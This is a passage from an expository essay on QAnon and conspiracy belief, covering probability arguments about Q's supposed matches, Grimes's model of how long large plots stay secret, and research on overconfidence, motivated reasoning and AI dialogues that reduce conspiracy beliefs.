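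QAnon also adds four claims to the first premise: that the abusers form a single ring, that the ring controls the government, that Trump is secretly destroying the ring, and that an insider is revealing this on a message board. Suppose someone is certain about Epstein and gives each of these claims one chance in ten, assuming the ones before it are true. They should then give the whole story one chance in 10,000. Only evidence about Q could raise that probability much, so the case for QAnon depends on the third premise.

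### How many matches to expect by chance

One of the handbook's proofs is that Q asked on 13 January 2018 whether readers trusted "the chain of command", and two days later the Defense Department tweeted the hashtag #chainofcommand. Another is that Q used the words "Bigger problems than ever before" on 24 April, and Trump said something very similar about Iran on 8 May. A third is that Trump once appeared next to a fire truck marked Q-74.

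Current Affairs points out that the hashtag advertised a television programme of that name, which anyone could have found in the listings. Trump had also used the phrase about Iran on 24 April, just before Q posted it, so Q could have copied him. The handbook says its contributors spent hours looking at pictures of fire trucks without finding another with one letter and two digits on its side, but the Current Affairs writer found one immediately.

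Debunking proofs one at a time is slow, though, and followers had plenty more. It is quicker to ask how many there should be if Q knew nothing. Q posted nearly 5,000 drops. Suppose each had a 1 in 200 chance of seeming to match some later piece of news. The expected number of matches is then

5,000 × 1/200 = 25

If the posts are independent, the number of matches will fall between 15 and 35 about 95 per cent of the time. The chance of no matches is 0.995 to the power of 5,000, or about 1 in 77 billion, so a complete lack of coincidences would be far stranger than any of the proofs.

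The figure of 1 in 200 is invented, but it may well be too low. If followers compare each drop with 20 tweets, speeches and photographs a day for two weeks, they make 280 comparisons. Even if the chance of a match in each comparison is only 1 in 56,000, the drop has about a 1 in 200 chance of matching something. A follower who says that the odds against a particular match were tens of thousands to one could therefore be right, but the match would still be unsurprising.

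Matches found by searching therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose a follower presents ten striking matches. The evidence is that a large group of people searched 5,000 drops and found at least ten. If Q was an insider, the group was almost certain to find that many. If Q was a hoaxer and the expected number of matches was 25, the group would still find at least ten about 9,998 times in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is at most about 1.0002, so the ten matches should barely change the follower's confidence that Q was an insider.

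Matches could have been good evidence under other conditions. If followers had counted every success and failure by a fixed rule and found 250 matches instead of 25, chance would have been a poor explanation. Even a single match would have been some evidence if a follower had written down in advance what Trump would say and on what occasion. The "tip top" request came close to this, but the follower had asked Trump to say the phrase in the State of the Union address, and he said it two months after the address.

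A fair count must also include Q's failed predictions. Q's first drop announced an arrest that never happened, and even by the handbook's account, Q kept promising "THIS WOULD BE THE WEEK" before weeks that turned out to be normal. A real insider should have been wrong less often, so the full record probably has a likelihood ratio below 1, however followers excused the failures.

Even if the third premise were true, the conclusion would not follow. An aide who saw Trump's tweets before he sent them could have produced impressive matches while inventing everything about the cabal.

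### How long a large plot stays secret

People often object to theories like QAnon that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how soon. Let N be the number of conspirators and p the chance that any one of them exposes the plot in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

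φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as a steady annual rate of exposure. If N stays constant, the chance that the plot has come to light within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that did come out: the Tuskegee study, misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, and PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. He assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million (4.09 × 10⁻⁶), based on 30,000 staff and six years. The FBI case gave a value about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest value to be generous to the conspirators.

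The theory that powerful people had Epstein murdered to stop him testifying is an example of a small alleged plot. If 20 people knew, φ is about 0.00008, and the chance of exposure within seven years is only 0.06 per cent. The lack of a confession is therefore almost no evidence either way, and people have to judge the theory on other evidence. The low chance of exposure is not evidence that anyone murdered him, and the official finding is suicide.

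QAnon's cabal is much larger. Followers expect thousands of arrests, and controlling the government, the media and Hollywood would presumably take more people than that. With 50,000 conspirators, φ is about 0.185, and the chance of exposure within 20 years is 1 − e^(−3.7), or 97.5 per cent.

Grimes's original formula was wrong for plots whose membership changes. It multiplied the whole elapsed time by the current rate φ, so as conspirators died, the chance that the secret had already come out could fall, which is impossible. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), readers were discussing the error within a week of publication. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the rate over time:

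L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

The correction does not change the results for plots of constant size, including both examples above. For a single event whose conspirators were 40 years old on average and then gradually died, it takes about 1,328 conspirators for the corrected chance of exposure to pass 5 per cent within ten years.

The choice of p matters more than this error did. A plot of 1,000 people has an 8 per cent chance of exposure in 20 years with Grimes's lowest p and a 99 per cent chance with his highest. His conclusion that plots of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable therefore does not hold at the lowest p, and three cases are too few to settle which value is closer to the truth.

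Hagen also objects that Grimes could only use conspiracies that people had discovered, so his sample leaves out the best-kept secrets. Grimes also counted whole institutions as conspirators. For a faked Moon landing, he used NASA's peak workforce of 411,000, although Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been able to reveal the truth. A leak may also not be enough to expose a conspiracy. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, disclosed some of the NSA's surveillance in 2006, seven years before Snowden, with little effect.

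These are good objections, and they make Grimes's exact percentages unreliable. Hagen is less convincing when he claims to have a simple proof that the analysis is invalid. He argues that the Tuskegee deception lasted 40 years, not the 25 that Grimes counted, and that this one case shows a large plot can survive for decades. But Grimes was estimating how likely that is, and one case does not make it likely. Putting 40 years into his formula lowers the Tuskegee estimate of p from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million, a small change given that his estimates of p already varied 60-fold.

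Hagen is more convincing when he says that it matters who could expose a plot and what they would gain by it. QAnon does very badly by this standard. The people best placed to look for evidence of the cabal are the president and military intelligence, who, according to the theory, already know about it and want to destroy it. Trump has spent nearly six years in office, with the power to declassify documents and appoint prosecutors, and has not produced the evidence. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) notes that missing evidence counts against a theory when people have looked for it and failed to find it.

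### Rejecting a theory without being able to rebut it

Few people who reject QAnon have worked through any of this. The blog essay *Conspiracy Theorists Aren’t Ignorant. They’re Bad At Epistemology* argues that most people would lose a debate with a committed conspiracy theorist. It describes a man who used to come to the author's campus to argue that the Earth is flat, and who made an argument about eclipses that most passers-by could not have answered.

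The essay also quotes Scott Alexander's account of believing in Atlantis as a teenager. He had read in a book about pyramids under the sea, learned to scuba dive, and found pyramid-like structures where the book said they were. The sceptics he consulted called believers stupid or racist and never explained the structures. He changed his mind only after learning how natural processes can make rocks look artificial, and noticing that the books about Atlantis disagreed on which ocean it was in.

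Someone who can't answer the flat-Earther's point about eclipses can still be right to reject it. Astronomers study eclipses closely and would probably have noticed a real problem. Their confidence is evidence that an answer exists. It also gives someone who finds the flat-Earther's argument convincing a reason to doubt their own reasoning. Philosophers call this second kind of reason higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has reasoned rather than about the subject itself.

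This justification is weaker against QAnon, whose followers say that the experts belong to the plot. But rejecting QAnon doesn't require much trust in experts. Anyone can check that the arrest predicted in the first drop did not happen. A sceptic also doesn't have to explain why Trump stood in front of 17 washing machines, because followers were looking for such coincidences everywhere and were almost certain to find some by chance.

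Many people reject QAnon simply because nobody they respect believes it. The essay calls this conformism and describes it as a fairly good way to arrive at true beliefs. But it can also lead people to reject real conspiracies. A person who relied on respectable opinion in 1968 would probably have dismissed COINTELPRO. In *Conspiracy Theory Phobia*, Juha Räikkä and Lee Basham complain that too many people dismiss conspiracy theories, often without properly evaluating the evidence.

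## Intelligence, thinking style and overconfidence

People who reason well probably reject QAnon more often, because it takes some reasoning to see why Q's matches prove nothing. The advantage seems modest, though. Reasoning well also involves several abilities and habits, and a person can have some without the others.

### What psychologists measure

Intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A typical test item might be to find the next number in the series 2, 6, 12, 20, which is 30 because the gaps grow by two each time. People taking such a test can see that the problem is difficult and are trying to solve it.

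Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a quick intuitive answer. Psychologists usually measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short trick problems. For example, if you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? Many people answer "first", but the correct answer is second. Almost anyone can work this out with a moment's thought, so people who are able to solve the problem can still get it wrong.

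Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own beliefs. It is measured with questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "Whether something feels true is more important than evidence", and disagreement earns a higher score. Because the result depends on how accurately people describe themselves, a follower who took to heart Q's advice to follow the facts might score well without ever having looked for evidence against Q.

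To measure how accurately people judge their own ability, researchers give them a test and then ask how many questions they think they got right. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, did this with 302 people. On six questions about numbers, such as how often a fair die should land on an even number in 1,000 rolls, people got 3.3 right on average and thought they had got 3.3. On six trick problems, they got 2.8 right and thought they had got 4.4. The same people who were well calibrated on average in the first test were overconfident in the second, probably because the wrong answers to trick problems feel obviously right.

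### How strong the link with belief is

Karlsson, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs*, cite a meta-analysis by Yelbuz and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies and found that analytic thinkers are less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. This was true whether researchers tested people's thinking or asked people to describe it. The effects were about medium in size, which by psychologists' usual conventions means a correlation of around −0.2 or −0.3. Another meta-analysis, by Stasielowicz, found that people with higher cognitive ability tended to believe less in conspiracy theories.

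Individual studies vary more. In Binnendyk and Pennycook's sample, belief in a list of 12 conspiracy theories correlated at −0.32 with scores on the trick problems and −0.24 with scores on the number questions. Mehl, Rief and colleagues (2025), in *Populist attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories*, asked nearly 500 people how much they liked effortful thinking and how far they trusted their intuition. With age, education and sex held constant, conspiracy belief correlated at −0.18 with liking effortful thinking and 0.36 with trusting intuition. Trusting intuition may therefore matter more than disliking effortful thinking.

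Mehl and colleagues also found that enjoying effortful thinking protected people less if they were strongly hostile to elites. This could matter for QAnon, whose main accusations are against elites. The effect was small and the study was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Karlsson and colleagues found no link between conspiratorial thinking and cognitive reflection. They sorted 430 Swedish adults and high-school students into four groups, from least to most conspiratorial, and the groups did equally well on the trick problems. But the most conspiratorial group had fewer than 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

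In Karlsson and colleagues' questionnaire, the strongest believers and the strongest disbelievers both described themselves as more analytical than the people in between did. The researchers suggest that people may come to a conspiracy theory by intuition and then use analysis to defend it, which would be a form of motivated reasoning. The strongest believers may also overrate how analytical they are, since they did no better on the test than the others.

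If reflection prevents belief in conspiracy theories, then getting people to reflect should reduce that belief. Swami and colleagues reported in 2014 that people prompted to think analytically became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. But as *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* notes, Većkalov and colleagues later repeated two of the experiments and failed to find the effect. This doesn't refute the idea that reflection protects people, since a brief prompt may be too weak to change how anyone thinks, but it means the evidence for the idea is mostly correlational.

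### How many able people still believe

A correlation of −0.2 leaves room for a large number of able believers. Suppose that ability (A) and readiness to believe (B) are both normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

B = −0.2 × A + 0.98 × e

where e stands for everything that affects belief but has nothing to do with ability. It also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 0.98 is the square root of 1 − 0.2², which keeps the standard deviation of B at 1.

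Now suppose that 15 per cent of people believe the theory. On a normal curve, these are the people whose B is above 1.04. The top quarter in ability are on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, but this lowers their average B by only 0.2 × 1.27, or about 0.25. Many of them are still above the cut-off. In a population of 1,000, the believers would be distributed like this:

| Ability | People | Believers | Share who believe |
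|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 250 | 24 | 9 to 10% |
| Middle half | 500 | 73 | 15% |
| Bottom quarter | 250 | 53 | 21% |

People in the bottom quarter for intelligence are more than twice as likely to believe as people in the top quarter, but about one believer in six comes from the top quarter. About 7 per cent of people with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would still believe.

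Even with a stronger correlation of −0.32, as in Binnendyk and Pennycook's sample, about 7 per cent of the top quarter would believe, compared with 26 per cent of the bottom quarter. If only 7 per cent of the whole population believed, as in Enders and colleagues' poll, a correlation of −0.2 would give about 4 per cent of the top quarter and 11 per cent of the bottom.

In PRRI's surveys, about 7 per cent of graduates and 21 per cent of other adults believed QAnon, a wider gap than the 11 and 19 per cent that a correlation of −0.2 would give. Graduates also tend to have different incomes, friends and news sources from other people, and any of these might affect what they believe.

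Believers like Jason Gelinas and Valerie Gilbert are therefore roughly what we would expect if the link is weak. In this example, ability accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in belief (0.2 squared). The other 96 per cent comes from other factors, including errors in measuring belief.

### Implausible theories and the wish for evidence

Most studies of conspiracy belief use theories that are false or far-fetched, such as a faked Moon landing. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* (Imhoff and Bertlich) argues that using such theories mixes up two tendencies. Someone who agrees that NASA faked the landing may be quick to suspect plots, or may be quick to agree with implausible statements of any kind.

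Imhoff and two colleagues tried to separate the two by inventing conspiracy theories. In one, a shadowy organisation called New Horizon uses AI to manipulate elections. In another, the unpopular government of "Lumaria" stages a terrorist attack on a railway station to rally voters. People in a pilot study found the first plausible and the second implausible. The researchers then asked new participants how much they agreed with theories of both kinds.

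People who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test agreed more with the implausible theories. So did people who saw profound meaning in randomly generated sentences like "As you self-actualize, you will enter into infinite empathy that transcends understanding." Neither measure was linked to agreement with the plausible theories.

The plausible and implausible stories might have differed in other ways, so in a second experiment the researchers kept the story the same and changed the evidence. Participants read about an event with several possible explanations, one of them a conspiracy. Over three rounds they received evidence that supported either the conspiracy or an innocent explanation. When the evidence favoured the innocent explanation, people who still endorsed the conspiracy tended to have a less rational thinking style and to be more impressed by the empty sentences. When the evidence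 favoured the conspiracy, thinking style made no difference to who endorsed it.

This is a good objection to the idea that suspecting plots is itself a sign of poor thinking, but it is weaker against more general measures of suspicion. Imhoff and Bertlich had hoped that agreement with vague statements, such as that secret organisations greatly influence politics, would be unrelated to cognitive reflection, but they found a weak link. They suggest this is because the participants were German and such statements are mostly untrue of Germany. They predict that the link would shrink or even reverse in a very corrupt country, where suspicious people would more often be right.

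The objection has little bearing on QAnon itself, which is one of the implausible theories, but it may help explain how capable people start to move toward it. If reflection gives no protection against plausible suspicions, an able person is as likely as anyone else to conclude that powerful men covered up Jeffrey Epstein's crimes, and in this case would be right. Reflection would help only once the claims became far-fetched, and by then the person might already trust the people making them. This is a conjecture, since the experiments did not follow anyone from a plausible theory to an implausible one.

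Ability also helps only if people use it. In a study that Karlsson and colleagues summarise, Ståhl and van Prooijen found that people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were less inclined to believe conspiracy theories only if they valued "epistemic rationality", or having good evidence for their beliefs. *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*, a review of 417 studies by Pilch, Turska-Kawa and colleagues (2023), mentions a similar result for intelligence. More intelligent people had a less conspiratorial outlook when researchers had first primed them to think about rationality.

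This could explain someone who checks every line of code at work but believes what feels right about politics. It fits QAnon's most enthusiastic followers less well, because they seemed to care about evidence. They may have wanted evidence for Q without wanting to know whether it was any good, and a questionnaire could easily fail to distinguish the two.

### Separating confidence from skill

Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand (2025), in *Overconfidently conspiratorial*, propose that conspiracy believers are overconfident in general, not just about their theories. Across eight studies, they tested 4,181 American adults, asked them how well they had done, and measured how strongly they believed various conspiracy theories. Believers consistently overestimated their scores.

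This could be a trick of arithmetic. Researchers usually calculate overestimation by subtracting the actual score from the estimated one, so

Cov(belief, overestimation) = Cov(belief, estimated score) − Cov(belief, actual score)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two things rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises. If believers do worse on the test, the last term is negative, and subtracting it pushes the total up. Believers will then look overconfident even if they are no more confident than anyone else. For example, suppose two people each guess that they got four questions right out of six. One got five right and the other got two. Only the second person overestimated, but they were equally confident.

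In Binnendyk and Pennycook's results for the trick problems, people who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories tended to estimate lower scores for themselves (a correlation of −0.16). They still looked more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.18 between belief and overestimation, because their actual scores were lower still.

Pennycook and colleagues dealt with the problem by statistically controlling for people's actual scores, which amounts to comparing people who did equally well, and by using a test on which skill hardly matters. In a version described by Binnendyk and Pennycook, people see ten fuzzy images for a fraction of a second each, and after each one they choose between two answers, such as "chimpanzee" and "baseball player". At the end, they estimate how many they got right beyond the five they could expect from guessing.

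On average, people got about 5.9 answers right and thought they had got 6.8. Those who gave high estimates did no better than those who gave low ones, so a high estimate reflected confidence rather than skill. In the sample of 302, conspiracy belief correlated at 0.34 with the estimated score but only −0.08 with the actual score. If 15 per cent of people were believers, the first correlation would mean that about 26 per cent of the most confident quarter believed, compared with 6 per cent of the least confident quarter.

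Pennycook and colleagues found that the link between overconfidence and conspiracy belief remained after they controlled for analytic thinking, narcissism and the need to feel unique. The link was strongest for the most extreme theories. Dolan (2025) reports in *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities* that the link disappeared for real conspiracies, such as the government's surveillance of civil rights leaders. Overconfident people therefore don't seem to be more suspicious in general.

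Other researchers have found similar patterns with different tests. *Exploring Meta-Reasoning Propositional Confidence in Conspiratorial Beliefs and Socio-Cognitive Polarization* describes an experiment with word puzzles, in which people tried to find one word that goes with three others (for "pine", "crab" and "sauce", the answer is "apple"). Some of the puzzles had no solution. People who were confident the impossible puzzles could be solved tended to believe more conspiracy theories about Covid-19. A Q drop with no hidden meaning is much like an impossible puzzle, and someone who is sure it has a solution will probably keep looking until something seems to fit.

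### Overestimating how many people agree

Pennycook and colleagues also asked people how many others shared their beliefs. A majority of participants believed the conspiratorial claim in only 12 per cent of cases, or about 18 of the 150 questions Pennycook mentions in his summary for a talk about the research. Believers thought they were in the majority 93 per cent of the time. They overestimated agreement more than fourfold, and the overconfident believers were especially prone to this.

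Believers might have exaggerated their support to make their side look strong. To test this, Pennycook and colleagues asked some people how many members of the opposing party agreed with them. According to Dolan, believers gave lower estimates for their opponents than for their allies, but even their estimates for opponents were far too high. The researchers conclude that believers really don't know how unusual their views are. Even people who thought scientists were hiding a flat Earth believed that most other people agreed with them.

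The 93 per cent figure alone doesn't show that believers are worse than other people at judging opinion. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Someone who makes this assumption will usually be right if their opinion is popular and wrong if it is unpopular. The further finding that overconfident believers made larger errors is better evidence that overconfidence is involved.

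Believers may also be right that the people they know agree with them. In *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia*, participants tended to report that people similar to them shared their conspiratorial beliefs. A QAnon follower who spent every evening talking to other followers could correctly observe that almost all of them agreed, and then wrongly assume that the rest of the country did too.

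It is uncertain whether QAnon's followers make this mistake about their own theory. They are still waiting for the Great Awakening, so they presumably think most people don't know the truth yet. But they might overestimate how many people already agree with them. A follower who knows she is in the minority would still be badly wrong if she thought that 40 per cent of the country shared her beliefs.

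### Whether overconfidence is a stable trait

In their explanation, Pennycook and colleagues assume that some people are more overconfident than others across tasks, which not all psychologists accept. Binnendyk and Pennycook quote Moore and Dev, who argued in 2017 that researchers had found only differences specific to particular tests. Most people overestimate themselves on hard tests and underestimate themselves on easy ones, so the same person can look overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. Binnendyk and Pennycook's own three measures of overconfidence correlated with one another at only 0.14 to 0.32.

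The two camps then designed a study together and agreed in advance on what would count as evidence. They gave 942 American adults several new tests on which performance was supposed to be random, as with the fuzzy images. People who were confident on one test tended to be confident on the others. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* concluded that overconfidence "might be" a trait.

In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) measured three forms of overconfidence: overestimating one's performance, overrating oneself compared with others, and being too certain of one's answers. They found that all three shared a common core, which was stable over short and long periods and was linked with narcissism and actively open-minded thinking.

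Some sceptics point out that tests which all ask about confidence in the same way can make people look more consistent than they are. When the tests and questions vary more, someone who overestimates their score on one test is often only slightly more likely to do so on another. The evidence now favours a general tendency to overconfidence, but probably a weak one, so people can still be realistic about one subject and overconfident about another. Gelinas could have judged his own software accurately and still overrated his understanding of politics.

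Skilled people can also be overconfident about their own skill. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* reports on 3,388 tournament chess players, who had almost 19 years of experience on average. Chess players have a public rating that goes up when they win and down when they lose. On average, the players still put their true ability 89 points above their rating. A player who overestimates their ability by that much expects to score about 62 per cent against an equally skilled opponent.

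People who decoded Q drops had no objective measure of their skill comparable to a chess rating. Other followers could praise a clever match but could not tell the person who made it whether it was correct. Asking decoders whether they might be wrong may not help much either. In Binnendyk and Pennycook's sample, people who said they were willing to question their own opinions were only slightly less confident about the fuzzy images (a correlation of −0.08). People generally notice bias more easily in others than in themselves.

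### What the correlations leave open

Overconfidence may lead people to believe conspiracy theories, as Pennycook thinks. Someone who trusts a first impression has little reason to check it. But believing a conspiracy theory could also make people overconfident, because they think they have seen through a deception that fooled the experts. A study that measures overconfidence and belief at the same time can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to measure people's confidence before those people encountered a theory, and then see who came to believe it.

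A third factor, such as careless survey answers, may also produce both. In an example from Imhoff and Bertlich, people who believed more conspiracy theories supported democratic principles less, which suggested that conspiracy theories undermine democracy. But the relationship collapsed once researchers controlled for belief in implausible statements unrelated to conspiracies.

Pennycook and colleagues recruited people through websites that pay them to take surveys. Dolan notes that people who deeply distrust institutions may avoid university research, so the most committed believers are probably missing from these samples. The studies also measured belief in many different conspiracy theories, and the results may not apply equally to QAnon.

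## Motivated reasoning and the response to counterevidence

Overconfidence may explain why people fail to check a belief, but not why they adopt that belief rather than another. Jason Gelinas grew agitated at the mention of Barack Obama, and Valerie Gilbert had suspected elites since her student days. Both accepted a story in which people they disliked were evil, and they may have believed it partly because they wanted to.

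Motivated reasoning is steered by a wish to reach a certain conclusion, not only by a wish to be accurate. The conclusion doesn't have to be pleasant. Presumably no follower of Q wanted children to be suffering, but many may have wanted Hillary Clinton to be guilty of something terrible, or wanted to hear that Trump was about to win.

### Wanting a conclusion and already believing it

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate or produce evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. It often accompanies motivated reasoning, because people usually want their beliefs to be true, but either can occur alone. A man convinced that his cough is cancer may dismiss a clear scan and so hold on to a belief he wishes were false. A couple who want to buy a cheap house may persuade themselves that the damp is harmless, although they had no opinion about the damp before they saw the price.

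Two people who apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence will still disagree if they started with different priors. The one who thought a claim very likely will still think it fairly likely, which can look like stubbornness to an opponent. Continued disagreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone is biased.

### How a wish affects reasoning

People can't believe whatever they like. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that they try to justify the conclusion they want well enough to persuade an impartial observer, and accept it only if they succeed. Wanting the conclusion affects what they remember, where they look for evidence and how closely they check it.

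In *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote that people ask "Can I believe this?" when they like a claim, and one supporting example is enough for a yes. When they dislike a claim, they ask "Must I believe this?", and one flaw in the evidence is enough for a no. Most political claims have both a supporting example and a flaw, so people can accept or reject them according to preference.

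Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated the difference in 1992 by giving students a strip of paper that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they were at risk of disease. The second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

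This can mislead someone who reads every result honestly. Suppose a test wrongly gives a sick person the all-clear one time in five. If she accepts the first all-clear but repeats any bad result up to twice, the chance that she ends up with an all-clear is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or nearly one half. Her mistake is in deciding when to stop.

Jitarth Jadeja may have made a similar mistake with his favourite proof of Q. He asked whether "tip top" could be a signal from Trump, and it could. To find out whether he had to believe it was one, he would have needed to check whether Trump had used such phrases at other times. The proof apparently satisfied him for more than a year.

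### Whether ability makes it worse

If motivated people look for flaws only in evidence they dislike, then those who are better at finding flaws might end up more biased. The best-known evidence for this comes from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They tested the numeracy of 1,111 Americans and then asked them to interpret the results of an invented experiment. In one version the experiment was about a skin cream:

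| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Only 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream improved (223 out of 298), compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't (107 out of 128). The cream seems to work at first glance because 223 is by far the largest number. Most people misjudged whether it worked, and the more numerate did better.

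Other participants saw the same numbers as results about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. For some, the correct reading was that crime fell after a ban, and for others that it rose. In this version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Among less numerate people, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to get it right than those whose politics did not. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

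Kahan argues that people make the effort to work out the percentages only when the easy answer is unwelcome. Numerate people can then find the correct answer, while others keep the easy one. Numerate people who like the easy answer don't check it, so they never discover that it is wrong.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have mostly supported the finding that people read numbers in line with their politics, but not the finding that numeracy makes this bias worse. Paul Connor and colleagues found this pattern when they gave 746 Western Europeans a version about immigration. Emil Persson and colleagues also found no clear sign that numeracy made the bias worse in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021). Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found none either in 2023, in a large probability sample of Americans. Kahan's original result depended on fairly few people,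 since each version of the task had only about 280 participants and a minority of them were highly numerate. It now seems more likely that numeracy neither increases the bias nor removes it.

In *Conspiracy Endorsement as Motivated Reasoning* (2016), Joanne Miller, Kyle Saunders and Christina Farhart studied beliefs more like QAnon. They asked Americans about conspiracy theories that made one party look bad, such as the claims that Obama was born abroad or that the Bush administration knew about the 11 September attacks in advance. Conservatives who knew a lot about politics and had little trust in other people and institutions were the most likely to endorse the theories that hurt Democrats. Knowledge did not have this effect among liberals.

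A quiz on political facts doesn't measure reasoning, though. Well-informed people may be better at recognising which theories favour their side. The finding could help explain someone like Gelinas, who disliked Obama and distrusted the political class, but it fits Gilbert and Jadeja less well because both came from the left.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich concludes from his experiments that myside bias is nearly independent of intelligence. He and Richard West told one group of American students that a German car was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill people in another vehicle, and asked if the United States should ban it. About 78 per cent said yes. They told another group that the dangerous car was an American model, the Ford Explorer, and asked if Germany should ban it. Only 51 per cent said yes. Students with high scores on university entrance tests were as biased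 as the rest.

David Perkins and colleagues found in 1991 that people with higher IQs gave more reasons when asked to discuss a public issue, but that nearly all the extra reasons supported their own side. An intelligent QAnon follower could therefore list more proofs than other followers without having thought any more about what might be wrong with those proofs.

Ability thus seems to do little to stop people from defending a false belief once they have it. This is compatible with the finding that able people are somewhat less likely to believe conspiracy theories in the first place.

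### Separating motive from prior belief

In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that most of these experiments can't show that wanting a particular answer caused the results, because Democrats and Republicans differ in their beliefs about the facts as well as their loyalties. A Democrat who has read for years that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to double-check a table that appears to show the opposite, even if she doesn't care what the answer is.

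Bayes' rule shows why it can be reasonable to judge evidence by its conclusion. Suppose Anna thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. Both read a report that says the claim is false. Before reading it, both thought the report was equally likely to be sound, meaning right 90% of the time, or worthless, meaning right half the time.

For Anna, a sound report had only an 18 per cent chance of contradicting the claim (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while a worthless one had a 50 per cent chance. Her credence that the report is sound should therefore fall to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or 0.26. The same calculation raises Ben's to 0.62. Although neither wanted a particular answer, they now disagree about the quality of the same report.

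The calculation also limits this defence. The chance that such a report contradicts the claim is 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so the odds on the claim should fall by a factor of 7/3. Anna's credence should drop from 0.9 to 0.79, and Ben's from 0.1 to about 0.05. Anna may reasonably think poorly of the report, but she should still become less confident in the claim. If her confidence stays the same or rises, her prior belief in the claim does not explain her response unless she thought the report was useless from the start.

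*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), by the same three researchers, measured what people already believed about the facts and controlled for it. Political identity still affected how people judged the evidence, but no more strongly among sophisticated people. The influence of prior beliefs, however, seemed stronger among them. A short questionnaire won't capture everything someone believes about an issue, so even the remaining effect of identity may be partly due to prior beliefs.

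Most people who read a correction shift their beliefs at least a little towards it. Researchers once thought that many people instead became more convinced of the false claim. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this "backfire effect" in 2010 among conservatives who read a correction to the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The effect became famous but has proved hard to reproduce. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no case of it.

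### Giving believers a good argument

Conspiracy theories might be an exception, since believers can treat any correction as part of the plot. They also hold the same theory for different reasons, so it is hard to give all of them relevant evidence. An explanation of how fire weakens steel is no use to someone whose suspicions about 11 September come from unusual share trading before the attacks.

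In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed conspiracy theories talk to a language model that could answer whatever they brought up. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

*Science* published an expression of concern about the paper in June 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explained that the researchers had found inconsistencies in how they screened participants and a coding error that had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected dataset under the original paper's title. It includes 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction is still about 20 per cent. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Nyhan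 told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two of their own experiments. The basic finding therefore looks secure.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why the dialogues work by removing possible causes one at a time. In the first study, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they found compelling and gave their reasons. GPT-4 summarised each person's theory in a sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had a three-round conversation with the model and rated the same sentence again. A second study of 903 people used GPT-5.2 and added a version in which people read one message instead of having a conversation, as well as a control group who talked to the AI about pets, firefighters or the medical system.

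| What participants received | Average fall in belief | Began above 50 and ended below it |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 points | 16.5% |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | 14.8% |
| Dialogue presented as a debate | 11.9 | 15.0% |
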